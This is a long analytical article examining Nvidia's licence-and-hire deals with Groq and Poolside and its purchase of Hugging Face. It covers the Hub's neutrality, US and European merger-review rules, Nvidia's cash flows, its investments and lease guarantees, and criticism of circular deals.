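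Nvidia has also made no public promise about usage data. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at Forrester, told SiliconANGLE that Nvidia will see which models and designs are becoming popular weeks before they reach the technology news, and can plan future chips accordingly. This probably overstates the advantage, since the Hub already publishes download counts and trending models. The private records are more sensitive because they could reveal which companies are testing which models, and perhaps which of Nvidia's customers are preparing to use a competitor's hardware. Rival chipmakers may also need to tell Hugging Face's engineers about a new chip before its release if they want it supported on the first day.

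### Would favouring its own chips pay?

The argument for trusting Nvidia is that keeping the Hub open to all hardware serves its own interest. Michael Monaghan, a partner at the investment firm Founder ETFs, told Axios that doing so "preserves its neutrality and retains the developers". The Hub is valuable to Nvidia because nearly everybody publishes there, and it would lose some of that value each time a major developer left.

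Nvidia's market share strengthens this argument. The senators estimate that Nvidia has about 90% of the market for high-end data-centre GPUs, so if the Hub leads a company to spend $100 million on them, Nvidia can expect about $90 million without any favouritism. Favouritism could win it at most the other $10 million.

But Nvidia's incentive to keep Hugging Face neutral depends on its market share. Its share is lower in inference, and lower still among people who run small models on laptops, so it has more to gain there from favouring its own chips. It would also have more to gain if AMD or Google began to take many of its customers. Its interest in neutrality is therefore strongest now, while it has little competition, and would weaken when rivals most needed a neutral platform. Developers also can't punish favouritism they don't notice, and a month's delay in supporting a rival's chip could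 look like an ordinary shortage of engineers.

Hartford expects Hugging Face to gradually favour Nvidia more. He told Forlini that it has had a "natural bias" towards Nvidia because so many people use Nvidia's chips, but that ownership will give it a reason to disfavour competitors. He thinks "the dynamics of ownership" would be enough to cause this, without a conspiracy. Roman Stanek, who runs the software company GoodData.AI, discussed what the deal implies about the market, telling SiliconANGLE that smaller, specialised models of the kind found on Hugging Face will eventually power 80% of AI applications.

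Microsoft's purchase of GitHub for $7.5 billion in 2018 is the closest precedent. Programmers feared that Microsoft would steer them towards its own products, and some moved their code to other sites. But GitHub stayed open to code written for any cloud or operating system, and it grew from 28 million users to more than 100 million in five years. Microsoft instead got its advantage from Copilot, GitHub's paid programming assistant, which started with an OpenAI model trained on public code from the site. Some of the programmers who had written that code sued.

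The precedent suggests Nvidia will probably keep its promise about chips. Hartford's worry is still reasonable, because Nvidia could gain small advantages in timing, defaults and data without breaking any of its public commitments. Stan (2026), in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*, wrote that US officials are asking whether Nvidia could use the platform to hurt rivals.

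### Why a licence with hiring would not have worked

Outsiders can only infer why Nvidia did not structure the Hugging Face deal like those with Groq and Poolside. Groq's chip design and Poolside's Model Factory were private, so Nvidia had to pay for access, but it could use them without the rest of either company. Hugging Face's most valuable software is public, so Nvidia could have copied Transformers and llama.cpp for free and tried to hire their maintainers with ordinary job offers.

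If Nvidia had only hired Hugging Face's engineers, it would not have owned the platform. The web address, user accounts, stored files and contracts with paying companies all belong to Hugging Face and would have stayed there. Nvidia would have had to open a second Hub and persuade 18 million people to move to it. The original Hub would have lost the staff who keep it running, which would have harmed the distribution of the open models that Nvidia wants people to use.

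A licence would also have left Hugging Face free to sell itself to someone else. Other bidders were already interested, so Nvidia could have paid billions for the engineers, and Salesforce or a cloud company could then have bought the site and gained its users. Groq's remaining business posed no such risk, because Nvidia did not need GroqCloud.

A large minority stake might have given Nvidia some influence, but Hugging Face had reportedly refused even a small one. Delangue was also looking for a home for the whole company, so a deal that separated the staff from the Hub would not have met his aim. He said all three founders and the entire team would join Nvidia and continue to run the Hub there as a neutral platform.

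Along with the platform, Nvidia takes on the burdens it avoided with Groq, including any legal claims arising from the July breach or from material users have uploaded. It also gets businesses it might never have chosen, such as a robotic duck on rollerblades that picks things up with its beak, which Hugging Face began selling in late August. SiliconANGLE reported sales of more than $5 million in five days, over twice what the whole company normally earns in that time.

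## Do these deals escape merger review?

The Groq deal closed without a merger review. The Hugging Face purchase has to go through one. Public sources don't show whether Nvidia reported any part of the Poolside deal. US law does not require companies to report a non-exclusive licence or a round of hiring, however much money is involved. The authorities can still investigate such a deal afterwards, and the Justice Department has been looking into the Groq deal for most of 2026.

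### What companies must report before closing

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to report large purchases to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department, one of which then handles the review. The duty applies when a company acquires voting shares, assets, or control of an unincorporated business. The reporting threshold was $126.4 million when Nvidia signed with Groq and rose to $133.9 million in February 2026. For deals worth up to $535.5 million, the duty also depends on the size of the two companies. Larger deals must be reported regardless of company size, unless an exemption applies.

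The companies must then wait 30 days. If officials still have doubts, they issue a "second request", a demand for documents and data that can take months to answer. After both companies have complied, they must normally wait another 30 days. These reviews often last about a year. Meanwhile the two businesses must operate separately, so the buyer cannot have the seller's engineers work on its own products.

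A licence generally counts as a purchase of assets only if it is exclusive. The FTC staff who interpret the rules look for the exclusive right to make, use and sell a product, which shuts out even the patent owner. Drug companies face a slightly stricter rule and must report some licences under which the owner keeps limited rights. After granting a non-exclusive licence, the owner can still do everything it could do before, so the staff do not treat the licence as a transfer of assets. Hiring a company's employees does not count as buying assets either, because the company does not own them.

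### Did Nvidia report the Groq and Poolside deals?

Nvidia and Groq did not file for a competition review, according to Techzine's *U.S. investigates Nvidia’s acqui-hire of Groq*, which cites Bloomberg. At $17 billion, the deal was more than 130 times the filing threshold, so only its structure kept it out of merger review. Nvidia's accounts are consistent with that structure in one respect, as they divide the entire recorded price between technology and goodwill, leaving no equipment or customer contracts that would have needed their own report.

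It is less clear whether Nvidia has to report the Poolside deal. The $6 billion licence would not need a report, for the same reason as Groq's. But Nvidia is also buying $1 billion of Poolside's shares, more than seven times the threshold, and this purchase may need a report because shares in startups usually carry votes. The lack of any public mention of a filing is only weak evidence that Nvidia hasn't made one, since the law keeps these filings confidential.

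Buyers don't have to report an investment if they hold 10% or less of the company purely as passive investors. Nvidia's new shares come to about 8% of Poolside, and whatever it already owned counts towards the limit. The agencies read the exemption narrowly and doubt that a competitor can be a passive investor. Nvidia and Poolside both publish open-weight models, so Nvidia may well have had to report the investment. A filing would also have brought the licence to officials' attention.

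### The rule against avoidance

Under a federal rule, 16 CFR 801.90, officials must disregard any transaction or device that companies use "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply" with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act's reporting requirements, and must apply the Act to the substance of the deal. Warren and Blumenthal relied on this rule in their letter to Nvidia, but they replaced its reference to the Act with "[antitrust law]", which makes the rule sound broader than it is. It covers only whether companies should have reported a deal, not whether the deal harms competition.

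Proving avoidance also requires more than a bad motive. If a deal would not have to be reported even if described accurately, there was no reporting obligation to avoid. A company that wants a non-exclusive licence and a team of engineers, and gets exactly that, has disguised nothing. To win, the Justice Department would have to show that Nvidia really acquired something reportable, such as a licence that was exclusive in practice. A side agreement that stopped Groq from licensing its designs to AMD would be strong evidence, but the companies have not published the contract, so nobody outside the investigation can check for one.

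The Justice Department enforced the rule against Canon and Toshiba over a 2016 deal. Canon wanted Toshiba's medical-equipment business, but Toshiba needed the money before its financial year ended, which left too little time for the usual reviews. The companies had a newly created shell company hold the business's voting shares for a token sum, while Canon paid Toshiba about $6 billion for an option to acquire those shares. The department treated this as a purchase by Canon, and in 2019 each company agreed to pay $2.5 million. That was an easier case than Groq because Canon ended up with the whole business, while Nvidia did not get all of Groq.

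Fines for failing to report are small for a company of Nvidia's size. The maximum in 2025 was $53,088 a day. From the announcement on 24 December 2025 to 5 December 2026, that comes to about $18 million, or a thousandth of what Nvidia paid. Nvidia earned that much about every 80 minutes in its last full financial year. The threat of a fine could hardly have influenced its choice, though an order affecting the technology or the staff would be far more serious.

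### How the authorities can challenge an unreported deal

Whether companies must report a deal does not determine whether it is legal. Section 7 of the Clayton Act, the main US merger law, prohibits a company from acquiring all or part of another's shares or assets if the effect "may be substantially to lessen competition". It has no minimum deal size and applies even to deals that companies did not have to report.

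In 2012, for example, Bazaarvoice bought PowerReviews, its main competitor in software for customer reviews, in a deal it did not have to report to regulators. The Justice Department sued after the purchase closed and won in 2014, and Bazaarvoice had to sell PowerReviews.

A licence can also fall under Section 7. In a 1960 case about Columbia Pictures, a federal court held that taking a licence could count as acquiring assets, although it allowed the deal. The licence gave Columbia exclusive rights to distribute another studio's films on television. It is much less clear whether a non-exclusive licence combined with mass hiring also qualifies.

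Stanciuc (2026), in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*, writes that the test in antitrust law is generally whether control of a company has changed hands, and that a non-exclusive licence does not transfer control. This describes the practical difficulty fairly but is slightly too favourable to Nvidia, because Section 7 covers "any part" of a company's assets. The government would not need to prove that Nvidia controls Groq, only that the licence and the engineers together amount to assets and that Nvidia's getting them may substantially reduce competition.

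The second step is difficult because Groq was so small. US agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding up the results. A merger raises that total by twice the product of the two companies' shares. In an already concentrated market, the agencies' 2023 guidelines presume harm if the increase is more than 100 points. With Nvidia at 90% and Groq's share written as *s*, also in per cent:

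2 × 90 × *s* > 100, so *s* > 0.56

If Nvidia's $194 billion of data-centre revenue represents 90% of the market, a share of 0.56% is worth about $1.2 billion a year. Groq was aiming for about $500 million in revenue in 2025, according to CNBC. The calculation is rough because the 90% refers to high-end GPUs and a court might consider inference chips separately. But on these figures the government could not rely on the presumption and would have to argue that Groq was about to become a much stronger competitor. The government's best evidence would be Groq's working third-generation chip and OpenAI's interest in it.

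The government could also sue under Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits a dominant company from preserving a monopoly by unfair means. Section 2 applies even without an acquisition, so the form of the deal would matter less. But the government would have to prove monopoly power and harmful conduct.

A case against the Poolside deal would be weaker under either law. Nvidia's Nemotron competes with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, Tencent, Mistral and others, so customers still have plenty of choice after losing one small developer.

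### The senators' case against the Groq deal

In a letter of 19 March 2026, the senators treated the licence and the hiring as one transaction (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They argued that a licence from Groq is worth much less to any other chipmaker now that the engineers have left, and that Nvidia will make all further improvements to the technology.

The senators also argued that customers were already losing a choice, pointing out that OpenAI agreed to buy 3 gigawatts of dedicated inference capacity from Nvidia after its talks with Groq ended. They asked what would happen to Groq's partnership with the US Department of Energy, which Groq had announced six days before the Nvidia deal. They warned that if one company controlled the American market, the United States would fall behind China, which is promoting open standards among its chipmakers. The last argument is the weakest, because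 China's progress also depends on export controls and manufacturing capacity, and the Groq deal affects neither.

In their letter, the senators asked Nvidia why it had not simply bought Groq, what share of Groq's staff it would hire, and whether other companies could still license the LPU. They gave Nvidia until 3 April to reply. Nvidia responded publicly that it "did not acquire Groq, which continues to be a separate and independent business", according to Intelligibberish's *Senators Probe NVIDIA's $20B Groq Deal for Antitrust Evasion* (2026). That does not explain why Nvidia didn't buy Groq, and neither side appears to have published a fuller reply.

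The best defence of the deal is that Groq kept its technology and a real business. It runs a cloud service with millions of users and can license its designs, and the engineers who went to Nvidia can leave for another employer. Nvidia could also have recruited them without paying Groq anything, which would have left Groq's shareholders worse off and the company with less money to continue.

Events since March mostly support the senators on chip competition and Nvidia on Groq's survival. Groq has grown as a cloud provider, but it is buying LPX racks from Nvidia rather than releasing a newer chip of its own. No other chipmaker has publicly taken a licence. Nvidia's defence does not answer the senators' main complaint, because Groq is now an Nvidia customer rather than a competing chip designer.

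The senators and many reporters have quoted a phrase from Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein. Rasgon told clients that antitrust seemed the main risk, but that a non-exclusive licence might "keep the fiction of competition alive". IEEE ComSoc's *Groq and Nvidia in non-exclusive AI Inference technology licensing agreement* quotes more of the note and also mentions Huang's close relationship with the Trump administration. The senators presented the phrase as a description of Nvidia's aim, but Rasgon was predicting how the structure might affect the antitrust risk and had no inside evidence of Nvidia's purpose.

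### What US agencies have done in 2026

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told Bloomberg in January 2026 that the agency had begun examining whether companies design such deals to avoid review, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (许, *规避反垄断审查？*). In February, Warren, Blumenthal and Senator Ron Wyden asked the FTC and the Justice Department to investigate several of these deals, including Groq's. They had raised the same concern with the previous heads of both agencies in July 2024.

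The Justice Department was by then already investigating the Groq deal. It opened its inquiry shortly after the December announcement and later sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). The New York Times, which first reported the inquiry in September, said the department could fine Nvidia but was unlikely to try to undo the deal. PYMNTS added that the department had reached no conclusion and might find that Nvidia did nothing wrong.

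Undoing the deal would be difficult. A court could cancel the licence but could not order engineers to return to Groq, which has since rebuilt itself around other work. Requiring Nvidia to license its improved LPU designs to competitors on fair terms would be more practical, and would address the senators' complaint that the original designs are losing value.

The Groq inquiry is part of a wider investigation of Nvidia that began under President Biden. Officials are asking whether Nvidia promised customers more GPUs if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. This question may matter more than the one about the missing report. If Nvidia used scarce GPUs to sell Groq processors, it would be using its dominance in one market to gain ground in another, whatever the legal form of the Groq deal. Nobody has published evidence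 that it did.

Nvidia responded in September that the Groq story showed the American system working "to promote innovation, reward entrepreneurs, and benefit consumers". Huang is close to the administration, and one of Groq's investors is 1789 Capital, where the president's son Donald Trump Jr. is a partner. But the investigation has continued under Trump, and there is no sign that the president has intervened.

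So far, US agencies have asked questions about licence-and-hire deals without establishing a rule. Companies planning one still don't know whether they need to report it. The FTC could remove much of this uncertainty by changing its definition of an asset purchase to include deals that combine a licence with hiring most of a company's technical staff, much as it wrote a special rule for drug patents in 2013.

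### How Britain and the EU treated Microsoft's Inflection deal

European authorities have gone further in defining deals like these as mergers. Their test case was Microsoft's March 2024 deal with Inflection AI, in which Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and paid about $650 million, largely for a non-exclusive licence.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided in September 2024 that the Inflection deal was a merger. Under British law, a merger requires two "enterprises" to come under common control, and the CMA found that a team with its know-how, together with the licence, could be an enterprise. It cleared the deal because Inflection was too weak a competitor for its loss to matter much.

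The European Commission also concluded that the deal was a merger, because Microsoft had obtained everything it needed to take over Inflection's position in the market. But Inflection's sales were too small for an automatic EU review. Seven member states asked the Commission to review the deal anyway, but withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail, that countries could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. The Commission therefore never decided whether the deal harmed competition. Germany's authority also considered the deal a merger but found that Inflection had too little business in Germany for a review.

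The Groq deal looks very similar under this approach. Nvidia got a non-exclusive licence and about 90% of Groq's staff, and it accounted for the deal as the purchase of a business. Accounting rules do not bind competition authorities, but their test for a business, an organised workforce and something for it to work on, is close to the CMA's idea of an enterprise. Nvidia's accounts would also be useful evidence of "substance" in the United States, although the American rules on licences make the argument harder there.

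The CMA normally has four months to open an in-depth investigation of a completed deal, counted from completion or from when the main facts become public. That period ended in spring 2026 for the Groq deal, so the CMA probably can't act on it any more. It can still investigate the Poolside deal until at least 20 December.

### Nvidia's record with ordinary purchases

Nvidia had good reason to expect a long wait if it tried to buy Groq. The table shows how long its main purchases took.

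| Deal | Announced | Outcome | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mellanox | March 2019 | Completed in April 2020, with conditions in China | 13 months |
| Arm | September 2020 | Abandoned in February 2022 | 17 months |
| Run:ai | April 2024 | Completed in December 2024, without conditions in the EU | 8 months |
| Groq (licence and hiring) | December 2025 | Closed by 25 January 2026 | About a month at most |
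| Hugging Face | September 2026 | Under review, due in the first half of 2027 | 4 to 10 months expected |

China approved the Mellanox purchase on condition that Nvidia supply its products on fair terms, not force customers to buy GPUs and networking equipment together, and keep its products compatible with competitors'. In September 2025 China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the country's antitrust law, in an investigation that covered those conditions. A buyer can therefore face an antitrust investigation over a formal purchase years after the authorities approve it.

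Nvidia also tried to buy Arm, whose designs are in nearly every smartphone and in many data-centre chips, including those of Nvidia's competitors. British and EU authorities had already opened in-depth investigations when the FTC sued to block the deal in December 2021. The companies gave up two months later, and Arm's owner, SoftBank, kept the $1.25 billion Nvidia had paid in advance.

Run:ai, whose software helps customers share GPUs among many jobs, was a much smaller purchase. Its sales were below the EU's thresholds, but Italy referred the deal to the Commission using a national power to examine smaller mergers. The Commission cleared the deal after a short review, though Nvidia went to court to dispute the Commission's right to review it. The US Justice Department also investigated the purchase and rivals' complaints about Nvidia, as GZERO Media's *all antitrust eyes are on nvidia*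 described in 2024.

This record explains the Groq deal well. Groq designed chips that competed with Nvidia's, so a formal purchase would have raised a more direct competition problem than Mellanox or Run:ai did. Even if regulators had approved it, a year-long review would have kept the two teams apart until about the end of 2026. By then Nvidia had announced the LPX, put it into production and found its first customers.

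Avoiding merger review only partly explains the Poolside deal. A purchase would probably have won approval, because Poolside was a small company in a crowded market. The deal's likely advantage over a purchase was speed, which matters when the leading open-weight models change every few months. Nvidia also avoided taking on the parts of Poolside it did not want.

The three deals fit the explanation that Nvidia avoids merger review when a licence and the staff will give it most of what it wants, and accepts review otherwise. With Hugging Face, it needed the Hub itself, which no licence would have provided. Nvidia agreed to that deal, its largest purchase of a whole company, while the Justice Department was already investigating it. That rules out the simpler theory that Nvidia uses licences because it can no longer face a review. The risk that regulators would block a purchase probably also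 mattered with Groq, the only direct competitor in chips among the three.

### Where the Hugging Face review stands

By early December 2026 no authority had publicly approved or challenged the Hugging Face purchase.

| Authority | Basis for a review | Public status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Justice Department | Purchase far above the reporting threshold | Asking questions; no public challenge |
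| European Commission | Probably needs a referral from a member state | No review announced |
| Germany and Austria | Thresholds based on the price of a deal | No review announced |
| UK CMA | Can call in deals by large companies with a link to Britain | No review announced |
| China's market regulator | Can call in deals below its thresholds | No review announced |

In the United States, officials want to know whether the purchase would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI", as Stan reported in October, citing Reuters. They are also asking how it would affect Hugging Face's competitors, according to EconoTimes. 方 (2026) wrote on 29 October, in *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭*, that the Justice Department had not publicly issued a second request. Such requests are not always public, so the review may have advanced since then.

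The department is also examining Nvidia's 2025 purchase of SchedMD, which makes open-source software for scheduling work on supercomputers. As with Hugging Face, Nvidia promised to keep the product open to everyone. Its treatment of SchedMD's users since then should give officials some evidence of whether it keeps such promises.

Hugging Face's revenue of about $150 million a year is too low for an automatic EU review, which requires at least two of the companies to have EU sales of more than €250 million each, or €100 million each under an alternative test. Germany and Austria can review expensive purchases of companies with low sales if the company does enough business in the reviewing country. Either could then ask the Commission to take over, and so could Italy, as it did with Run:ai. France's competition authority is also investigating Nvidia, but for its conduct rather than this purchase.

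China could be the least predictable jurisdiction. Hugging Face almost certainly earns too little there to require a filing, but the regulator can demand one anyway, and it already has a dispute with Nvidia over Mellanox. Chinese developers also depend on the Hub to distribute models such as Qwen abroad, so the government has a reason to care who owns it.

No authority has publicly proposed conditions. Making Nvidia's neutrality pledge binding would not prevent subtler kinds of favouritism, because the pledge is too general. The Justice Department's 2011 settlement over Google's purchase of ITA Software, whose program powered many flight-search sites, offers a better model. Google had to continue licensing the software to competing travel sites for five years and keep their confidential data away from its own flight-search team.

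Similar terms for Hugging Face could require it to support rival chips on the same schedule as Nvidia's, choose inference providers by published criteria, and keep other chipmakers' plans from Nvidia's chip designers. An independent monitor would need access to the Hub's internal records to enforce these terms.

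## How do the deals fit with Nvidia's other uses of its cash?

At their headline prices, the three deals cost about what Nvidia's business generates in fourteen or fifteen weeks. Nvidia spends much more on share buybacks and on stakes in other companies, including its customers. It has also agreed to cover up to $105 billion of payments if OpenAI defaults on leases in Ohio. The three deals mostly pay for things Nvidia will use itself. The stakes and guarantees help other companies buy its chips, so they are more open to the criticism that Nvidia funds its own sales.

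### What Nvidia earns and spends

Nvidia reported $74.4 billion of cash from operations in the six months to 26 July 2026. It spent only $4.4 billion on capital items such as buildings and equipment, because other companies manufacture its chips. The remaining $70.0 billion, known as free cash flow, is about $2.7 billion a week. At that rate, Hugging Face costs a little under five weeks of free cash flow, and the $17 billion for Groq is a little over six weeks.

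Nvidia's profit for the same period was much higher, at $118.0 billion, but a lot of it had not arrived as cash. It included $23.7 billion of gains on shares in other companies. Customers' unpaid bills also grew by $24.6 billion, and Nvidia put another $10.2 billion into inventory. So free cash flow is a better guide than profit to what the company could afford.

The table lists the main sources and uses of cash in those six months.

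| Cash in | $ billion | Cash out | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 74.4 | Shares in other companies | 42.4 |
| New borrowing | 24.9 | Buybacks of Nvidia's own shares | 39.0 |
| Sales of shares in other companies | 7.2 | Dividends | 6.3 |
| | | Taxes on employees' stock | 4.5 |
| | | Capital spending | 4.4 |
| | | Instalment to Groq | 2.9 |
| | | Purchases of whole companies | 0.3 |

Buybacks and dividends used about 65% of the free cash flow. The remaining $24.7 billion did not cover the shares Nvidia bought in other companies, and in June it borrowed $25 billion by selling bonds. Nvidia therefore has to choose between uses of its money, but it is not short of funds. It ended July with $56.6 billion in cash and debt securities, more than four times the price of Hugging Face.

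Nvidia could most easily free up more cash for deals by buying back fewer of its own shares. At the pace of those six months, it spends the price of Hugging Face on buybacks every nine weeks. In May it also raised its quarterly dividend from 1 cent to 25 cents a share. The dividend now costs about $6 billion a quarter, as much as the Poolside licence.

The deals looked even smaller against the next quarter's results. In the three months to 25 October, Nvidia earned $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion and returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, more than twice the Hugging Face price. If free cash flow was the same share of revenue as in the previous six months, Nvidia generated about $46 billion, and the Hugging Face price would equal less than four weeks of that. In September the board approved another $150 billion of buybacks, leaving $227.3 billion to spend, nearly six times the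 headline cost of all three deals.

Nvidia normally publishes its full quarterly filing with its results, but this time it promised the filing in "the coming weeks" (Oreskovic, 2026, *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets*). The July filing therefore remains the best source for much of the detail on stakes and guarantees.

The largest claim on Nvidia's future cash is its orders for memory, manufacturing capacity and other supplies. These commitments reached $390 billion in October, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), up from $119 billion in April and $279 billion in July. Nvidia can cancel or reschedule some of them, but a fall in demand for chips could still leave it paying for parts it does not need. Shilov's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) puts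 the total at $540 billion when Nvidia's promises to customers are included. With that much on order, Nvidia has a strong reason to spend a few tens of billions of dollars on finding more buyers.

### Stakes in other companies

The three deals, the stakes and the guarantees use Nvidia's money in different ways.

| Use | Size | What Nvidia gets | When it pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three deals | $38.9 billion at headline prices | Technology, staff and the Hub | At closing or in instalments |
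| Stakes in other companies | $98.9 billion held and $25 billion committed in July 2026 | Shares that may rise or fall in value | When it buys the shares |
| Lease guarantees | Up to $108.5 billion | More data centres for its chips | Only if a tenant defaults |
| Share buybacks | $39.0 billion in six months | Fewer Nvidia shares in issue | When it buys the shares |

Nvidia's stakes in other companies were worth $40.0 billion in January 2026 and $98.9 billion six months later. The increase came from $42.4 billion of share purchases and $23.7 billion of gains, less $7.2 billion of sales. The gains made up 17% of Nvidia's pre-tax profit, so its reported earnings now depend noticeably on the value of other AI companies.

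Nvidia could not quickly raise cash by selling these shares. About half of the total is in private companies, and temporary restrictions prevent it from selling $36.9 billion of its listed shares. Subject to conditions, it has promised to invest another $25 billion in private businesses, including AI developers and companies that finance data centres. It expects to pay $18 billion of that by the end of January 2027, which is more than the total price of Hugging Face.

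Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in August that the company had invested nearly $50 billion in AI labs. Estrada reported that she called this "a meaningful commitment" but "a small fraction" of the free cash flow Nvidia expected. The sum is about 71% of Nvidia's free cash flow from the previous six months, or 36% of a full year's at that pace. It is a small fraction only if the comparison is with several years of free cash flow and the boom continues.

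### The guarantee for OpenAI's site in Ohio

A guarantee requires no money at first. Nvidia promises a landlord that it will make certain payments if the tenant does not, which makes it easier for the landlord to borrow and build.

In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee leases for OpenAI at a campus in Pike County, Ohio, owned by the energy company SB Energy. The guarantees cover leases for about 4.25 gigawatts of computing equipment and cannot exceed $105 billion in total. That maximum is about nine months of Nvidia's free cash flow and eight times the price of Hugging Face.

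Nvidia's actual exposure will grow slowly. SB Energy plans to build the data centres in nine phases and finish the first in Nvidia's fiscal year ending in January 2029. Each guarantee generally takes effect when its lease begins, and the guaranteed amount should then fall over the 20-year term. Nvidia covers only defined parts of the rent and power bills. The guarantees end early if OpenAI gets a high enough credit rating.

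In return, the site will use only Nvidia's AI systems, with limited exceptions. Nvidia can also choose to support another 3.8 gigawatts there, which would almost double the project. Nvidia is putting its credit at risk in Ohio to keep out other companies' chips, although it has promised to keep supporting those chips at Hugging Face.

Smaller guarantees for other cloud companies could cost Nvidia up to $3.5 billion. Nvidia has also signed agreements worth $36 billion with AI cloud companies that buy its systems. It commits to renting computing capacity from them, but they can rent the same capacity to anyone who offers a better price. Each of those customers reduces what Nvidia pays, and in some cases Nvidia receives part of the revenue. The agreements may therefore cost Nvidia very little if demand is strong, but if demand is weak, it will be paying to use chips it has already sold.

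### Why cheaper models could help Nvidia

People who use AI pay for a model, a cloud service and chips, even if they see only one bill. If models and cloud services become cheaper, people will use more AI and need more chips. Economists call products that people use together complements, and a seller of one usually benefits when the other gets cheaper. Jed Ellerbroek applied this reasoning to the Hugging Face purchase when he told Axios that the answer for Nvidia was to "commoditize other layers of the AI technology stack", meaning turn models and cloud services into interchangeable, low-margin products.

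Suppose a developer charges $10 for a million tokens, of which $4 pays for chips and $6 covers its other costs and profit. Competition from open-weight models forces the price down to $6, and customers respond by using twice as many tokens, so they now spend $12 instead of $10. Spending on chips doubles from $4 to $8, while the amount left for the developer's other costs and profit falls from $6 to $4.

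The example assumes that a token still needs the same amount of computing, but many open-weight models are cheap partly because they need less. If a new model halves the computing per token, customers must use twice as many tokens to keep Nvidia's sales level. Cheaper models therefore help Nvidia more reliably when the savings come out of other companies' profits than when they come from efficiency.

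A second weakness is that the closed-model developers are also Nvidia's customers. The high prices they charge help pay for their enormous data centres. If open models took much of their revenue, these developers might cut orders faster than smaller companies could replace them, and Nvidia's shares in AI labs would lose value too. OpenAI would also find it harder to pay its rent in Ohio. Nvidia is therefore supporting both open and closed models, and it can do well whichever wins, as long as total demand for computing keeps growing. But it has less to gain from a sudden collapse in model prices than the simple argument suggests.

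### How dependent Nvidia is on a few customers

Ellerbroek's 70% estimate covers Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI. At the rate of the quarter to October, they would bring Nvidia $81 billion in revenue every three months. If they shifted a tenth of that spending to their own chips, Nvidia would lose about $8 billion a quarter, more than the one-off fee for Poolside's licence.

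Nvidia's own figures also show concentration, but among its direct customers. Three of them supplied 16%, 15% and 13% of revenue in the six months to July. Direct customers include manufacturers that build servers for other companies, so these percentages do not show who ends up using the chips. Ellerbroek tries to estimate this, but outsiders cannot check the estimate against the published accounts.

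Nvidia's customer base appears to be widening. The company splits its data-centre revenue into sales to the largest cloud and internet companies, which it calls hyperscale customers, and sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Sales to the second group rose 195% in the year to October, to $47.5 billion, and their share of data-centre revenue grew from about 31% to 44%.

Nvidia described the same trend in August. It said that "one lab alone was driving the buildout" a year earlier, but that several leading labs, many startups and "a thriving open-model ecosystem" were now buying computing power. Nvidia is probably right about the direction of the change but overstates its size, because AI clouds often rent their chips to the big labs. In its results published in November, Nvidia said that Anthropic is getting more Nvidia capacity through cloud providers, according to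 TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Reports Q3 2026 Earnings of $115.8 Billion*. Some of the sales in the second group may therefore depend on the same few companies.

Nvidia encourages other developers to work on open models and also spends its own money on them. In July it had $29 billion of cloud computing commitments to support its work on open models, including Nemotron, and on software for self-driving vehicles. That is more than twice the price of Hugging Face. The open letter that Huang signed in July 2026 fits Nvidia's commercial interest so well that it is weak evidence of any other reasons he has for supporting open models, but the computing commitments are strong evidence that the company takes the strategy seriously.

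### Which deals fit the argument?

The Hugging Face deal fits best. The Hub makes free models easy to find and use, and many of the 200,000 companies on it could start buying chips, directly or through a cloud service. If the purchase persuades more of them to run open models, Nvidia will depend less on its seven largest customers.

The Poolside deal also fits, but less neatly. A strong Nemotron model that anyone can download would put pressure on the prices of closed models, and Nvidia would not need to earn anything from it. But the main attraction of Poolside's latest model was its efficiency. If customers moved from a model like Nemotron 3 Ultra to one like Laguna, they would have to generate about seven times as many tokens before Nvidia sold more chips. Coding agents might well generate that many, because they work for hours and try many solutions, but this is not certain.

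The Groq deal fits least well, because Groq made chips that competed with Nvidia's main product rather than complementing it. Nvidia also aims the LPX at customers who will pay several times the usual price for very fast answers, which has little to do with making AI cheap. At best, the deal fits because fast chips could make open models more attractive.

The Groq deal also supports the strategy by removing an independent chip supplier. Cheap models and cloud services benefit Nvidia only if chips stay profitable, because in a competitive chip market the savings would go to users instead. Nvidia therefore gains from more competition among model developers and cloud companies and less among chipmakers. Antitrust officials would have good reason to look at the deals together, even though Groq and Hugging Face do completely different things.

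### Is Nvidia funding its own sales?

According to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Spent $70 Billion on Corporate Deals to Fuel Chip Demand* (2026), Nvidia has drawn criticism for "circular deals", in which it invests in companies that buy its chips, such as OpenAI and CoreWeave. Critics worry that some of Nvidia's revenue is its own money coming back, which would make demand look stronger than it is.

If Nvidia invests $10 billion in an AI lab and the lab spends it all on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue. It keeps about 75% of revenue after production costs, so the chips cost about $2.5 billion to make and the gross profit is about $7.5 billion. Nvidia also owns the shares it bought for $10 billion, and its net cash cost is about $2.5 billion before tax and other expenses.

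This can be an excellent investment if the lab succeeds, but if it fails, Nvidia loses both the value of its stake and a customer. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, had a similar problem after the telecoms boom of the 1990s. It had lent heavily to its customers, and when they ran out of money it lost both the loans and the orders.

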